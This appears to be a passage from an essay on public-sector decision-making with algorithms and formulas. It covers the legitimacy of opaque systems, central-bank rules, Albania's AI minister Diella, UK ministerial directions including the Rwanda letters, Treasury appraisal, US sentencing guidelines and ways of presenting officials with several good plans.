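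Like consent, authorisation requires that people know what they are agreeing to and can withdraw their agreement. Lazar concludes that the powerful must be able to explain their decisions, primarily to the political community and not just to the individuals affected. They should be able to show which rules and evidence a system uses, whether a small change in the data would have reversed the result, and how the authority for the decision comes from the public. He imagines a town that uses a computer to appoint 1,000 litter constables in secret and keeps no record. When a constable orders a passer-by to pick up some rubbish, he can't prove his authority, and Lazar thinks he therefore has none.

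He also thinks a community that doesn't understand its own decisions is less self-governing. Someone who lives by her horoscope and happens to do well is less in charge of her life than someone who makes the same choices for reasons she understands.

One objection is that patients would choose a treatment that works better over one that doctors can explain. Lazar replies that medicine has clinical trials, doctors whom patients have reason to trust, and interests that doctors and patients share, while public algorithms often lack all of these. The reply is fair, but it means his demand for explanations is weaker where a government can test a system properly and has earned its citizens' trust. He requires people who have the authority to use the system and can account for it, but he does not require a person to make each decision.

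### The queen and the sage

Chomanski (2022) partly accepts Danaher's argument. He agrees that a lack of citizen understanding and participation is some reason to think a government decision less legitimate, but he rejects the stronger claim that a decision can't be legitimate unless citizens understand it and take part in it.

He also accepts that citizens need more than the ability to understand a system in principle. In his example, a city invites everyone to a public consultation in a place that only a helicopter can reach. Learning to follow an algorithm also takes resources, and the people assessed by welfare and policing systems often have the fewest. He thinks that telling someone how different data would have changed her result doesn't solve this, because she would need technical knowledge to tell whether the explanation was reliable.

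Chomanski denies that opacity is a formidable obstacle to legitimacy. He imagines a queen, Oona, who judges criminal cases. She wants to please the nobles and is harsher when hungry. Then a sage who never explains her reasoning starts to advise Oona, and independent auditors find that Oona's verdicts become more accurate. Next, Oona develops a skill she can't put into words, and her accuracy improves again. If we welcome that, Chomanski argues, we should equally welcome her reaching the same accuracy by deferring to the sage whenever they disagree, because in both cases she can't give reasons for some verdicts.

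He adds that losing a judge's reasons matters less than we think. In several studies, the factors judges said they considered were a poor guide to what predicted their decisions. Most voters also know little about how their governments make decisions, with or without algorithms. He therefore suggests judging algorithmic government by whether it improves outcomes.

But Oona's deference differs from her skill because she is the queen. If the sage settles every disagreement, the sage has become the judge, and nobody appointed her. The kingdom could fix this by appointing the sage openly, so the objection is only to delegating secretly. A bigger problem is that the story needs auditors who know who was guilty. No auditor can check in the same way whether a minister should have built road plan B or plan C. Voters' ignorance is also less damaging to democracy than Chomanski suggests, as long as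 journalists and opposition politicians can find out how a decision was made and tell them. They can't do that if nobody understands how the decision was made.

### Tying the government's hands

The discussion so far has assumed that it is good for officials to be free to depart from a formula. In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed that this freedom can do harm even when officials are competent and want what the public wants. Suppose a government doesn't want anyone to build on a flood plain, and announces that it won't protect houses there. Once the houses exist, protecting them is the best policy. People foresee this and build, so the government would have done better if it had been unable to change its mind.

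Central banks have the same problem. Inflation that nobody expected can reduce unemployment for a while, because workers have already agreed their wages and rising prices make it more profitable to employ them. In a simplified model, the bank tries to make this loss as small as possible:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\pi^2 - b\,(\pi - \pi^e)$$

Here π is inflation, π<sup>e</sup> is the inflation people expected, and *b* is how much the bank values a surprise. Expectations are already fixed when the bank acts, so its best choice is always π = *b*. If *b* is 4, the possible outcomes are:

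| | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank promises zero and keeps its promise | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| The bank promises zero and surprises people | 0% | 4% | −8 |
| People see the surprise coming | 4% | 4% | 8 |

Surprising people with inflation gives the lowest loss, but they soon learn to expect it, and the economy then has 4% inflation and no extra jobs. A bank that chooses the calculated optimum every time therefore ends up worse off than a bank that is unable to choose it.

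This is the best argument for giving a decision to something that nobody can tempt or pressure, but it doesn't have to be a machine. Many countries have given monetary policy to central bankers whom politicians can't easily dismiss. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers found in 1993 that rich countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation and no worse growth or unemployment. Part of the reason for the lower inflation may be that countries whose voters hate inflation are more likely to set up independent banks.

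A stricter approach would bind the bankers to a formula. The economist John Taylor proposed one for the interest rate, *i*, in 1993:

$$i = 2 + \pi + \tfrac{1}{2}(\pi - 2) + \tfrac{1}{2}y$$

In this formula, *y* is the percentage by which the economy's output is above its sustainable level, and is negative if output is below it. If output is at that level, the rate should be 4% when inflation is 2%, and 7% when inflation is 4%. Taylor did not want central banks to follow the formula mechanically.

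In November 2015 the US House of Representatives passed the FORM Act, which would have required the Federal Reserve to give Congress and its auditors the rule it was using and justify any difference from Taylor's rule within 48 hours of each policy meeting. The bank could have abandoned its plans when conditions changed, but would have had to explain why and submit an updated rule within 48 hours. Janet Yellen, who chaired the Federal Reserve, called the bill "a grave mistake" and warned that it would expose interest rates to political pressure. The House passed a similar proposal in 2017, but neither became law. Since then, the bank's reports to Congress have usually compared its interest rate with those that several formulas would give.

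Both sides wanted people to go on setting interest rates, but they disagreed about whether those people should have to defend their decisions against a single formula. The bill's supporters were right that a stated rule makes it harder for a bank to give in quietly to a president who wants low rates before an election. But nobody can observe *y* directly. Athanasios Orphanides showed in 2001 that Taylor's formula gave quite different rates with the figures available at the time than with later, corrected ones. If economists estimate that output is 2% below its sustainable level when it is actually at that level, the formula gives a rate one percentage point too low. An auditor could then criticise the bank for departing from a mistaken rate.

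### Whether the power to take it back is enough

Defenders of delegation usually point out that elected politicians can reverse it. This answers much of Locke's objection, because a parliament that can repeal a delegation has only lent its power.

It also weakens the commitment, because nobody will believe a central bank's promises if the government can overrule it whenever it likes. Susanne Lohmann argued in 1992 that the best arrangement lets the government overrule the bank but makes this hard enough that it happens only in emergencies. British law works roughly like this. The Treasury can give the Bank of England orders about monetary policy in "extreme economic circumstances", but an order lapses after 28 days unless both Houses of Parliament approve it. No government has ever used this power.

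A power may go unused because people are content or because it is too hard to use. Since 1996 Congress has had a fast procedure for overturning agencies' rules. By the end of 2024 it had used the procedure to overturn 20 rules out of tens of thousands, nearly all soon after the presidency changed parties.

*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) describes how officials can lose control of decisions while keeping the formal power to make them. Emperors of China's Tang dynasty used palace eunuchs to carry urgent military orders because the civil service was slow. These messengers came to decide which reports the emperor saw first, and eventually had more power than his chancellor. Software that selects a minister's documents and drafts her decisions is in a similar position. If approving a well-written draft takes a minute and checking the records behind it takes a week, she will tend to approve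 it without checking.

Niu also compares countries between 2016 and 2024 and finds fewer publicly recorded AI failures where the state was more capable and more digital. This fits the theory that such states deal with failures internally before the public hears of them, but it could also be that their AI systems fail less often.

A legislature that wants to be able to take a decision back from an automated system needs to know how well the system performs and needs people who could do the work without it. A welfare department that has dismissed its caseworkers, for example, cannot switch off the software without stopping benefits.

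### Albania's AI minister

Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced in September 2025 that an AI system called Diella would join his cabinet. Diella had started that year as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the government's online portal. According to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*, Rama said Diella would manage and award all public tenders and make them "100%" free of corruption. The government didn't explain how people would oversee it.

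Diella's title of minister had little legal substance. Under Albania's constitution, only someone who could be elected to parliament can become a minister, and the president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. Diella has no ministry, staff or budget of its own. ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción* (2026) reports that the government never named a person who would be legally responsible for Diella's decisions, and that the opposition Democratic Party has taken the question to the Constitutional Court. El País's *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa* (2026) reports that the opposition had asked whom the police would arrest if Diella made a mistake or helped a fraud. Rama answered that the government was delegating only the fast processing of data to Diella, not final decisions.

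A year after the appointment, the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network found that Diella's role in tenders was still unclear. The head of the procurement agency told the network the project was still in development and that her colleagues had only just finished drafting the technical specifications.

On 17 November 2026, Rama announced a second system, Gjoni (Kokonozi, 2026, *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*). He now promised that losing bidders could check every page of the process by hand, and that it would not be "closed off on Diella's screen" (Albeu, *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*). Under the new procurement model, artificial intelligence is supposed to analyse risks and prepare documents, and Diella will manage a virtual file on each business so that firms needn't gather the same papers for every bid (Albeu, *Rama on the new procurement model*). The economy minister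 aims to bring AI into procurement in autumn 2027 (Media and Information Agency, 2026, *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*).

None of these accounts mentions a tender that Diella had decided. Rama had announced a system that would decide tenders, but by late 2026 his government was planning one that would give advice instead.

Meanwhile, prosecutors accused managers of AKSHI, the state agency that built and runs Diella, of rigging tenders for a criminal group, and put its director and her deputy under house arrest. ABC Color notes that there is no sign that anyone used Diella itself for this. But the case exposes a weakness in Coglianese and Lehr's point that algorithms have no interests of their own. Rama likes to say that Albania is a country of cousins, and the people who choose Diella's criteria and maintain its data have relatives they could favor.

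### What the public wants

In 2021, IE University in Spain asked 2,769 people in 11 countries whether they would replace some members of parliament with an algorithm. Among Europeans, 51% were in favour. Support was 66% in Spain, but 69% of British respondents were against. Respondents may have been expressing annoyance with politicians as much as trust in algorithms. When the Pew Research Center asked Americans in 2025 what role AI should play in deciding how to govern the country, most said it should play no role at all.

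People seem more willing to accept an algorithm that shares a decision with politicians than one that decides alone. Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich (2020) asked 572 Germans to judge different ways of deciding the European Union's budget. Respondents tended to consider the decision illegitimate if an algorithm made it alone. When elected politicians and an algorithm decided together, respondents rated the process and its results about as highly as when politicians decided without one, though they thought the shared arrangement gave citizens less of a say.

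If legitimacy depends on authorisation, as Lazar believes, these preferences matter morally, and a government can't ignore them just because its system performs well. But a favourable survey wouldn't amount to authorisation, because the respondents haven't seen what the system would do to them.

Tessa Haesevoets and colleagues (2024) ran three studies in Britain. Participants wanted AI to have much less influence on public decisions than politicians, human experts or citizens, and preferred it to give advice. But they rated AI's contribution to a decision's legitimacy about the same as that of politicians, and both below that of experts and citizens.

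## How to depart from a recommendation and answer for it

If calculations are only advisory, officials need a way to reject their recommendations and answer for doing so. Britain has a formal procedure for ministers who want to spend public money against the judgement of their most senior civil servant.

### The ministerial direction

The permanent secretary who heads a British government department is usually also its *accounting officer*, who answers personally to Parliament for the department's spending. She has to check significant proposals against four tests. Spending is *regular* if the law and Parliament's approval cover it, and *proper* if it meets the standards of conduct that Parliament expects. It must also be *value for money*, and it must be *feasible*, meaning that the department can carry it out. The Institute for Government, a think tank, dates the value-for-money test to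 the 1990s and the feasibility test to 2011.

If a proposal fails a test, the accounting officer tells the minister, and they try to fix the problem. Ministers who get such a warning normally choose something else, according to the Institute for Government (2021). A minister who wants to go ahead anyway must give a written order, called a *ministerial direction*. The accounting officer carries out the order and sends the papers to the Comptroller and Auditor General, who runs the National Audit Office and informs the Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs who examine government spending.

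Since 2011 the government has normally published these orders, according to its collection *Ministerial Directions*. If one has to stay confidential, the accounting officer shows it to the chairs of the Public Accounts Committee and of the committee that oversees the department. The chairs also learn why it is confidential and when that should end, according to a Treasury answer on Parallel Parliament. Northern Ireland has its own version of the procedure, and the Department of Finance's *Ministerial Directions* gives officials there a simple test for whether to ask for an order, which is whether they could defend the spending if challenged.

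Directions are rare. A written answer to an MP in Hansard's *HC Deb 24 July 2000 vol 354 cc482-3W* (2000) lists eight from 1990 to 1994 and 17 from 1995 to 1999. The earlier figure may be too low, because departments did not have to tell the Treasury about value-for-money directions until December 1994, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 23 February 1999 vol 326 c231W* (1999). The Institute for Government counted 55 from 1990 to early 2015, only five of them after the 2010 election. Civil Service World's *Ministerial directions shot up amid pandemic, analysis finds* (2021) reports seven in 2018, five in 2019 and 19 in 2020. No year between 1990 and 2022 except 2020 had more than nine. The government's collection has a heading for every year from 2018 to 2026.

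These counts are a poor measure of how often ministers ignore good advice. Most of the 2020 directions authorised help for businesses during the pandemic, when officials had no time to gather evidence of value for money. Some only allowed departments to exceed their spending limits. A low count may mean that warnings work, or that officials don't like asking for a direction.

Some objections turn out to be right. In June 2015, ministers directed the Cabinet Office to pay £3 million to Kids Company, a charity for vulnerable children, and the charity closed that August. The Institute for Government thought it unusual for an objection to prove right so quickly. It also noted that the government had taken more than two weeks to publish the order.

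### The Rwanda letters

In April 2022 the home secretary, Priti Patel, planned to send some asylum seekers to Rwanda, which would decide their claims and take legal responsibility for them. The partnership was reported to cost £120 million (Dunton, 2022, *Rwanda asylum scheme will boost Home Office staff wellbeing, Patel says*). The day before the public announcement, her permanent secretary, Matthew Rycroft, wrote to her that the scheme was regular, proper and feasible, and objected only on value for money (Rycroft, 2022, *Letter from Matthew Rycroft to Rt Hon Priti Patel (accessible)*). He wrote that it would be expensive and could pay for itself only by deterring people from entering the country illegally. He did not believe anyone could obtain enough evidence to show that it would deter enough of them, but he added that it still might, and that it was "entirely appropriate" for her to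 make the judgement.

Patel (2022) replied the same day in *Response from Rt Hon Priti Patel to Matthew Rycroft (accessible)*. She accepted that the government could not accurately model the deterrent effect from the start. But the asylum system already cost more than £1.5 billion a year, and she argued that without action costs would keep rising and people would keep dying. She thought it "imprudent" to let the lack of modelling delay the policy, and directed Rycroft to go ahead, "managing the identified risks as best you can".

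Patel was right that uncertainty isn't automatically a reason to do nothing. But the harm of doing nothing is only a reason to do something that works, and she offered little evidence that this scheme would. She named Denmark, Greece and Australia as countries with successful deterrents, but didn't explain how their policies resembled hers. She also didn't say how many people the scheme had to deter, or what result would persuade her to end it.

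Green (2022), in *What the Home Secretary’s Ministerial Direction on Rwanda signifies*, points out that a direction shows that the department's most senior official wants the minister to take responsibility for the decision, not that the policy is wrong, unlawful or bound to fail. Patel became accountable for the judgement that the scheme was worth its cost. Rycroft remained accountable for the quality of his advice, for his finding that the scheme passed the other three tests, and for running it well.

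Rycroft's finding that the scheme was regular proved the more important one. In November 2023 the Supreme Court ruled the policy unlawful because Rwanda might send refugees back to countries where they would be in danger. His view had not been unreasonable, since the High Court had found the policy lawful a year earlier. Parliament then passed a law declaring Rwanda safe, but a new government cancelled the scheme in July 2024, before anyone was removed by force. The new home secretary, Yvette Cooper, told MPs that the scheme had cost £700 million and that four people had gone to Rwanda, all voluntarily.

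By then Patel had been out of office for almost two years, so the direction did little to make her face consequences. Its main value was as a public record of what she knew, what she assumed and why she went ahead. Australia needed a royal commission to establish the same things about Robodebt.

A ministerial direction transfers accountability, but it can't transfer moral responsibility in the same way. If an official knows that a policy will do serious wrong, the direction does not excuse her for carrying it out, and she may have to resign instead. Rycroft objected only that the evidence was too weak to justify the spending, and an official can reasonably leave that kind of risk to a minister, whom voters can remove.

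### Value for money as a judgement

Accounting officers judge value for money using the Green Book, the Treasury's appraisal manual. One of its main measures is the *benefit-cost ratio*, the monetary value of a proposal's benefits divided by that of its costs, both discounted to the present. Participants in HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025* (2025) complained that projects could get money only if their ratio was above a threshold, such as 1 or 2. The threshold then became a target, and officials spent too much of their time putting prices on benefits to reach it.

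A threshold can also make a decision depend on bookkeeping. Suppose a road would cost £100 million, bring benefits worth £230 million, and do £20 million of harm through extra emissions. Analysts can add the harm to the costs or subtract it from the benefits:

$$\frac{230}{100+20} \approx 1.9 \qquad\qquad \frac{230-20}{100} = 2.1$$

The net benefit is £110 million either way, but a department with a threshold of 2 would reject the road in one case and build it in the other.

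HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026) therefore forbids officials to judge value for money by thresholds. It defines value for money as a "balanced judgement" about the best use of public resources to achieve a proposal's objectives. Officials must consider how well an option meets those objectives, its costs and benefits (including those they can't price), its effect on the public finances, who gains and who loses, and the risks. A proposal with a benefit-cost ratio below 1 may still be value for money if it has large benefits that officials can't price, but a high ratio can't make up for failing to achieve the objectives.

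This changes what counts as a departure. Officials rank the options by ratio or net benefit, then apply the balanced judgement and recommend a single preferred option. A minister who accepts that option on their advice is following their recommendation, even if another option has a higher ratio. The Treasury also makes decision-makers responsible for balancing the considerations, so ministers and officials could each claim that the other did the balancing. That would be harder if the advice always showed which option came first on the numbers alone and which consideration moved another ahead of it.

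### Switching values

The Treasury also requires officials to calculate *switching values* for the preferred option. A switching value is the value of an assumption at which the option would stop being value for money or another option would overtake it. In the earlier road example, £2.7 million and £6 million per death avoided are switching values, because the best plan changes at those prices.

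Patel could have used one. In June 2023 the Home Office assessed a bill under which people who arrived illegally could be removed to a country such as Rwanda. It estimated that each removal would cost £169,000 and save £106,000 that the government would otherwise spend on the person in Britain, a net cost of £63,000. Deterring someone from coming at all would save the whole £106,000. If *d* is the share of would-be arrivals who are deterred, and the government removes all the others, the policy breaks even when

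$$106{,}000\,d = 63{,}000\,(1-d), \qquad \text{so} \qquad d = \frac{63}{169} \approx 37\%$$

Nobody knew what share of people the policy would deter. But a minister who knows that it must deter more than a third can say whether she believes it will, and Parliament can ask for her reasons.

Officials can also use switching values for benefits that they can't price. Suppose a ferry service to an island of 2,000 people would cost £50 million over its lifetime and bring priced benefits of £40 million, a benefit-cost ratio of 0.8. To justify the cost, its other benefits, such as keeping the community alive, must be worth at least £10 million, or £5,000 per islander. The Treasury wants officials to say whether such a figure is likely, based on past evidence. Some ministers will still find it hard to judge whether the benefits are worth that much, but this is much easier than estimating what a community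 is worth.

A switching value can mislead because it changes only one assumption at a time, while big projects often have both lower benefits and higher costs than expected. If a project has benefits of £120 million and costs of £100 million, its benefits would still exceed its costs if either the benefits fell by 16% or the costs rose by 19%. But if the benefits fell by 10% and the costs rose by 10%, it would make a loss, with benefits of £108 million and costs of £110 million.

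### Whether the new rules weaken discipline

Supporters of the changes think benefit-cost ratios had come to dominate decisions, as Civil Service World's *Shorter, better, fairer, stronger* argues. But a fixed threshold has the advantage that nobody can argue their way past it. If officials may count unpriced benefits, a minister can nearly always find some to justify a favourite project.

Prospect's *The truth about the Treasury's Green Book* (2025) approves of the Treasury's review but argues that past governments gave analysis too little weight. Its main example is the HS2 high-speed railway. The 2009 appraisal suggested that the benefits might justify the huge cost but also found the project risky. The costs then grew and the benefits shrank. The article accepts that no cost-benefit analysis is definitive, but says ministers should treat a poor estimated return as a warning.

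HM Treasury denies that it has lowered its standards. Proposals with low benefit-cost ratios must still face rigorous scrutiny, and the government now publishes the business cases for major projects. Publication is the stronger safeguard, because outsiders can check whether officials named an unpriced benefit at the start or added it after seeing a low ratio.

The looser definition may also reduce the number of ministerial directions. An accounting officer asks for a direction when a proposal fails a test. If she can count more considerations towards value for money, fewer proposals will fail and fewer ministers will have to explain themselves in writing. An accounting officer under pressure could have approved the Rwanda scheme by describing the hope of saving lives in the Channel as a large unpriced benefit.

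The Treasury has said its new approach will shape decisions on Northern Powerhouse Rail, a plan for better railways across the north of England. In July 2026 the Public Accounts Committee's *Northern Powerhouse Rail* reported that the government had capped the project's cost at £45 billion before anyone had fully designed or costed it, and that it was unclear how the Treasury chose the figure. The committee did not blame the Green Book, and a threshold would not have helped, because without a settled route nobody can calculate a reliable ratio for a railway or make a balanced judgement about it.

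### Reasons for leaving the range

American federal judges at first had to follow a sentencing formula and later could treat it as advice. The formula, known as the federal sentencing guidelines, took effect in 1987. The guidelines give each crime a level from 1 to 43 and put each offender in one of six categories according to past convictions. A table then gives the sentencing range. For example, the range for a level 20 crime by someone with little or no record is 33 to 41 months. The guidelines give a judge a numerical recommendation, though they don't optimise anything.

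At first, judges could leave the range only if a case had some important feature that the US Sentencing Commission, which writes the guidelines, had not adequately considered. This was close to Meehl's broken-leg rule. In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court held that binding guidelines violated the right to a jury trial, because they could require a judge to impose a longer sentence based on facts that no jury had found. The court made the guidelines advisory, but judges must still calculate the range and give specific written reasons for a sentence outside it. In *Gall v. United States* (2007), the court added that a major departure needs a more significant justification than a minor one.

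Sentences became more consistent under the binding guidelines and less consistent afterwards. James Anderson, Jeffrey Kling and Kate Stith found in 1999 that the expected gap between two typical judges' average sentences fell from 4.9 months just before the guidelines to 3.9 months in their early years. Crystal Yang found in *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (2014) that being assigned a judge one standard deviation harsher than average added about 2.8 months to a sentence before *Booker* and about 5.9 months after the court's decisions of 2007. Judges appointed after *Booker* also seemed less attached to the guidelines than those who had worked under the binding version.

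So a duty to give reasons did not keep judges consistent. Judges who disagree about what punishment is for can give careful reasons for very different sentences. The advisory system has more noise, in the sense used in *Noise*, but it let judges correct a bias. The guidelines had long treated a gram of crack cocaine like 100 grams of powder cocaine, which produced consistently severe sentences, mostly for black defendants. In 2007 the Supreme Court let judges reject that ratio, and in 2010 Congress reduced it to 18 to 1.

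The Sentencing Commission changed the procedure again with amendments that took effect on 1 November 2025. Before then, judges had to calculate the range, consider the manual's list of approved grounds for leaving it, and then turn to the general aims of sentencing set by Congress. In practice, they increasingly relied on the general aims alone. The amendments removed the middle step and nearly all of the listed grounds. The commission said it did not intend to change sentences, and judges can still rely on the same facts as before. But their reasons may be harder to compare without a standard list, which makes it easier to count how often judges use each reason and to notice when a court uses one oddly.

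### Asking for several good plans

Directions and sentencing guidelines both start from a single recommendation. An analyst can instead ask the computer for several plans that score almost as well as the best one but differ from it as much as possible. If *x\** is the best plan, *f* is the objective function and ε is the loss of score that the analyst will tolerate, the computer looks for the plan *x* that achieves

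$$\max_x \; \text{distance}(x, x^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x) \ge f(x^*) - \varepsilon$$

Once a model has produced a recommended plan and one alternative, it can search again for a plan that differs from both. Downey Brill argued for this use of models in *The Use of Optimization Models in Public-Sector Planning* (1979). Every model of a public problem omits some aims, so the plan people would prefer overall may be one the model ranks slightly lower.

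For example, if each death avoided is valued at £7 million, three of the four road plans score close together: C at £520 million, B at £500 million and D at £496 million. An analyst who tolerates a loss of up to £25 million from the top score would show the minister all three, including D, a compromise that doesn't rank first at any value per death avoided.

The method can also show which features a good plan can't do without. In 2021, Fabian Neumann and Tom Brown applied it to a model of a fully renewable European electricity system. They found a wide range of systems that cost no more than 0.5% above the minimum. But every system within 10% of the minimum needed wind power, on land or at sea, along with some hydrogen storage and a stronger grid. A government could therefore give way to people who oppose wind turbines near their homes, provided it built enough turbines at sea.

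San Francisco used a related approach for its school timetable, working with two of the researchers from Boston. In *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, Lian says that policymakers understand the aims and limits but can't solve the optimisation, while researchers have the algorithms but don't understand the policy well enough to know what to optimise. Arthur Delarue, Zhen Lian and Sébastien Martin therefore did not ask the district to settle its weights in advance. According to the Darden School of Business, where Delarue works, their algorithms searched more than a septillion possible timetables for thousands of "reasonable" ones, and the team built interactive tools for policymakers to explore them.

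The start times the district chose for the 2021–22 school year saved more than $5 million in bus costs and met a new California law on later start times before it took effect. Boston had ended up changing none of its schools' start times, but INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025) reports that this district's change covered all 133 of its schools.

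The comparison doesn't prove that the tools made the difference. California's law was going to force many schools to change anyway, whereas Boston could keep its old times. The results also come from the researchers and their institutions. But a study of another San Francisco policy, the zones that determine which schools a child can attend, also suggests that such tools help. In *Optimization Meets Participation*, Jeloudar, Lo and Mentzer note that people often struggle to state their preferences before they have seen workable plans.

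Showing several plans gives a good deal of power to whoever selects them, because that person decides what counts as "reasonable" and how far below the best score a plan may fall. If a San Francisco family needed a timetable that the filter had removed, nobody using the tools would have seen that timetable. The analysts should therefore publish the filter and let people ask what would be lost by including a plan of their own. The advantage of showing several plans is that the decision-maker can't just accept the answer. A minister shown three plans has to choose one and needs a reason for her choice.

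### Reasons for saying yes

A single recommendation is usually easier to follow than to reject. If Rycroft had found the Rwanda scheme good value, Patel could have gone ahead without writing to him. A judge who stays within the sentencing range has less to explain than one who leaves it. Each rule makes sense alone, but together they give officials an incentive to defer.

Suppose that an official thinks a yes-or-no recommendation has a probability *q* of being wrong. A wrong decision does harm *L*, and departing costs her *c* in extra work and possible criticism. Following then has an expected cost of *qL*, and departing has an expected cost of (1 − *q*)*L* + *c*, so she will depart only if

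$$q > \frac{1}{2} + \frac{c}{2L}$$

If *L* is 10 and *c* is 2, she follows every recommendation unless she thinks it is at least 60% likely to be wrong, so she follows some that she believes are probably wrong.

Requiring extra paperwork to depart from a recommendation discourages departures, which can be good. Most of the bail judges in the study by Angelova and colleagues made predictions worse when they overrode the algorithm, so a little discouragement might have helped. But paperwork deters timid and busy officials more than overconfident ones, and it may stop a clerk who has noticed a wrong date of birth from overriding the recommendation. It is also harder to justify for decisions about values, where no record shows that the formula is usually right.

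The obvious remedy is to require reasons for following a recommendation as well. Some versions of this already exist. American law requires federal judges to state reasons for every sentence, but the Supreme Court said in *Rita v. United States* (2007) that a judge who simply applies the guidelines won't necessarily need to explain at length. In Britain, since 2017, accounting officers have had to assess the government's biggest projects against the four tests and publish a summary, even if they have no objection. The public can learn from the summary why the official approved a project, but not why the minister wanted it.

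If officials have to explain every decision, many will write "I agree with the assessment" and move on. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock's research review, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), found that people thought more carefully if they knew before deciding that they would have to explain how they reached the decision to someone whose views they didn't know. If they knew what the audience wanted, they tended to agree with it, and if they learned only afterwards that they would have to explain the decision, they tended to defend it. An official who knows that their manager likes the software is therefore likely to write reasons for following it without thinking much harder.

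A more promising rule is to have officials record a provisional view before they see the recommendation. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested several ways of making people think before accepting an AI system's advice, including asking for their own answer first. These methods reduced overreliance more than explaining the advice did, but participants liked them less. The records would also show whether officials ever change their minds, in either direction, after seeing the recommendation. The rule is better suited to files that take an hour to review than to those that take a minute.

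The time it takes to give reasons matters most for routine decisions. Suppose officials handle 100,000 recommendations a year and follow 80,000 of them. If they spent ten minutes writing reasons for each one they followed, it would take about 13,300 hours, or the work of eight full-time staff. The department could instead require full reasons for a random 2% of those 80,000, which would take about 270 hours. Officials would have to know about the sampling in advance but not which cases would be picked, and they would have to write their reasons before anyone knew how the case turned out. Someone outside their team should read these reasons alongside the reasons for a sample of departures, without knowing what the system had recommended.

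Ministers make few enough large spending decisions that they could write a short letter for each one, whether or not the accounting officer objects. In it, the minister would name the assumption the decision most depends on, give its switching value, and say what result would make them stop.
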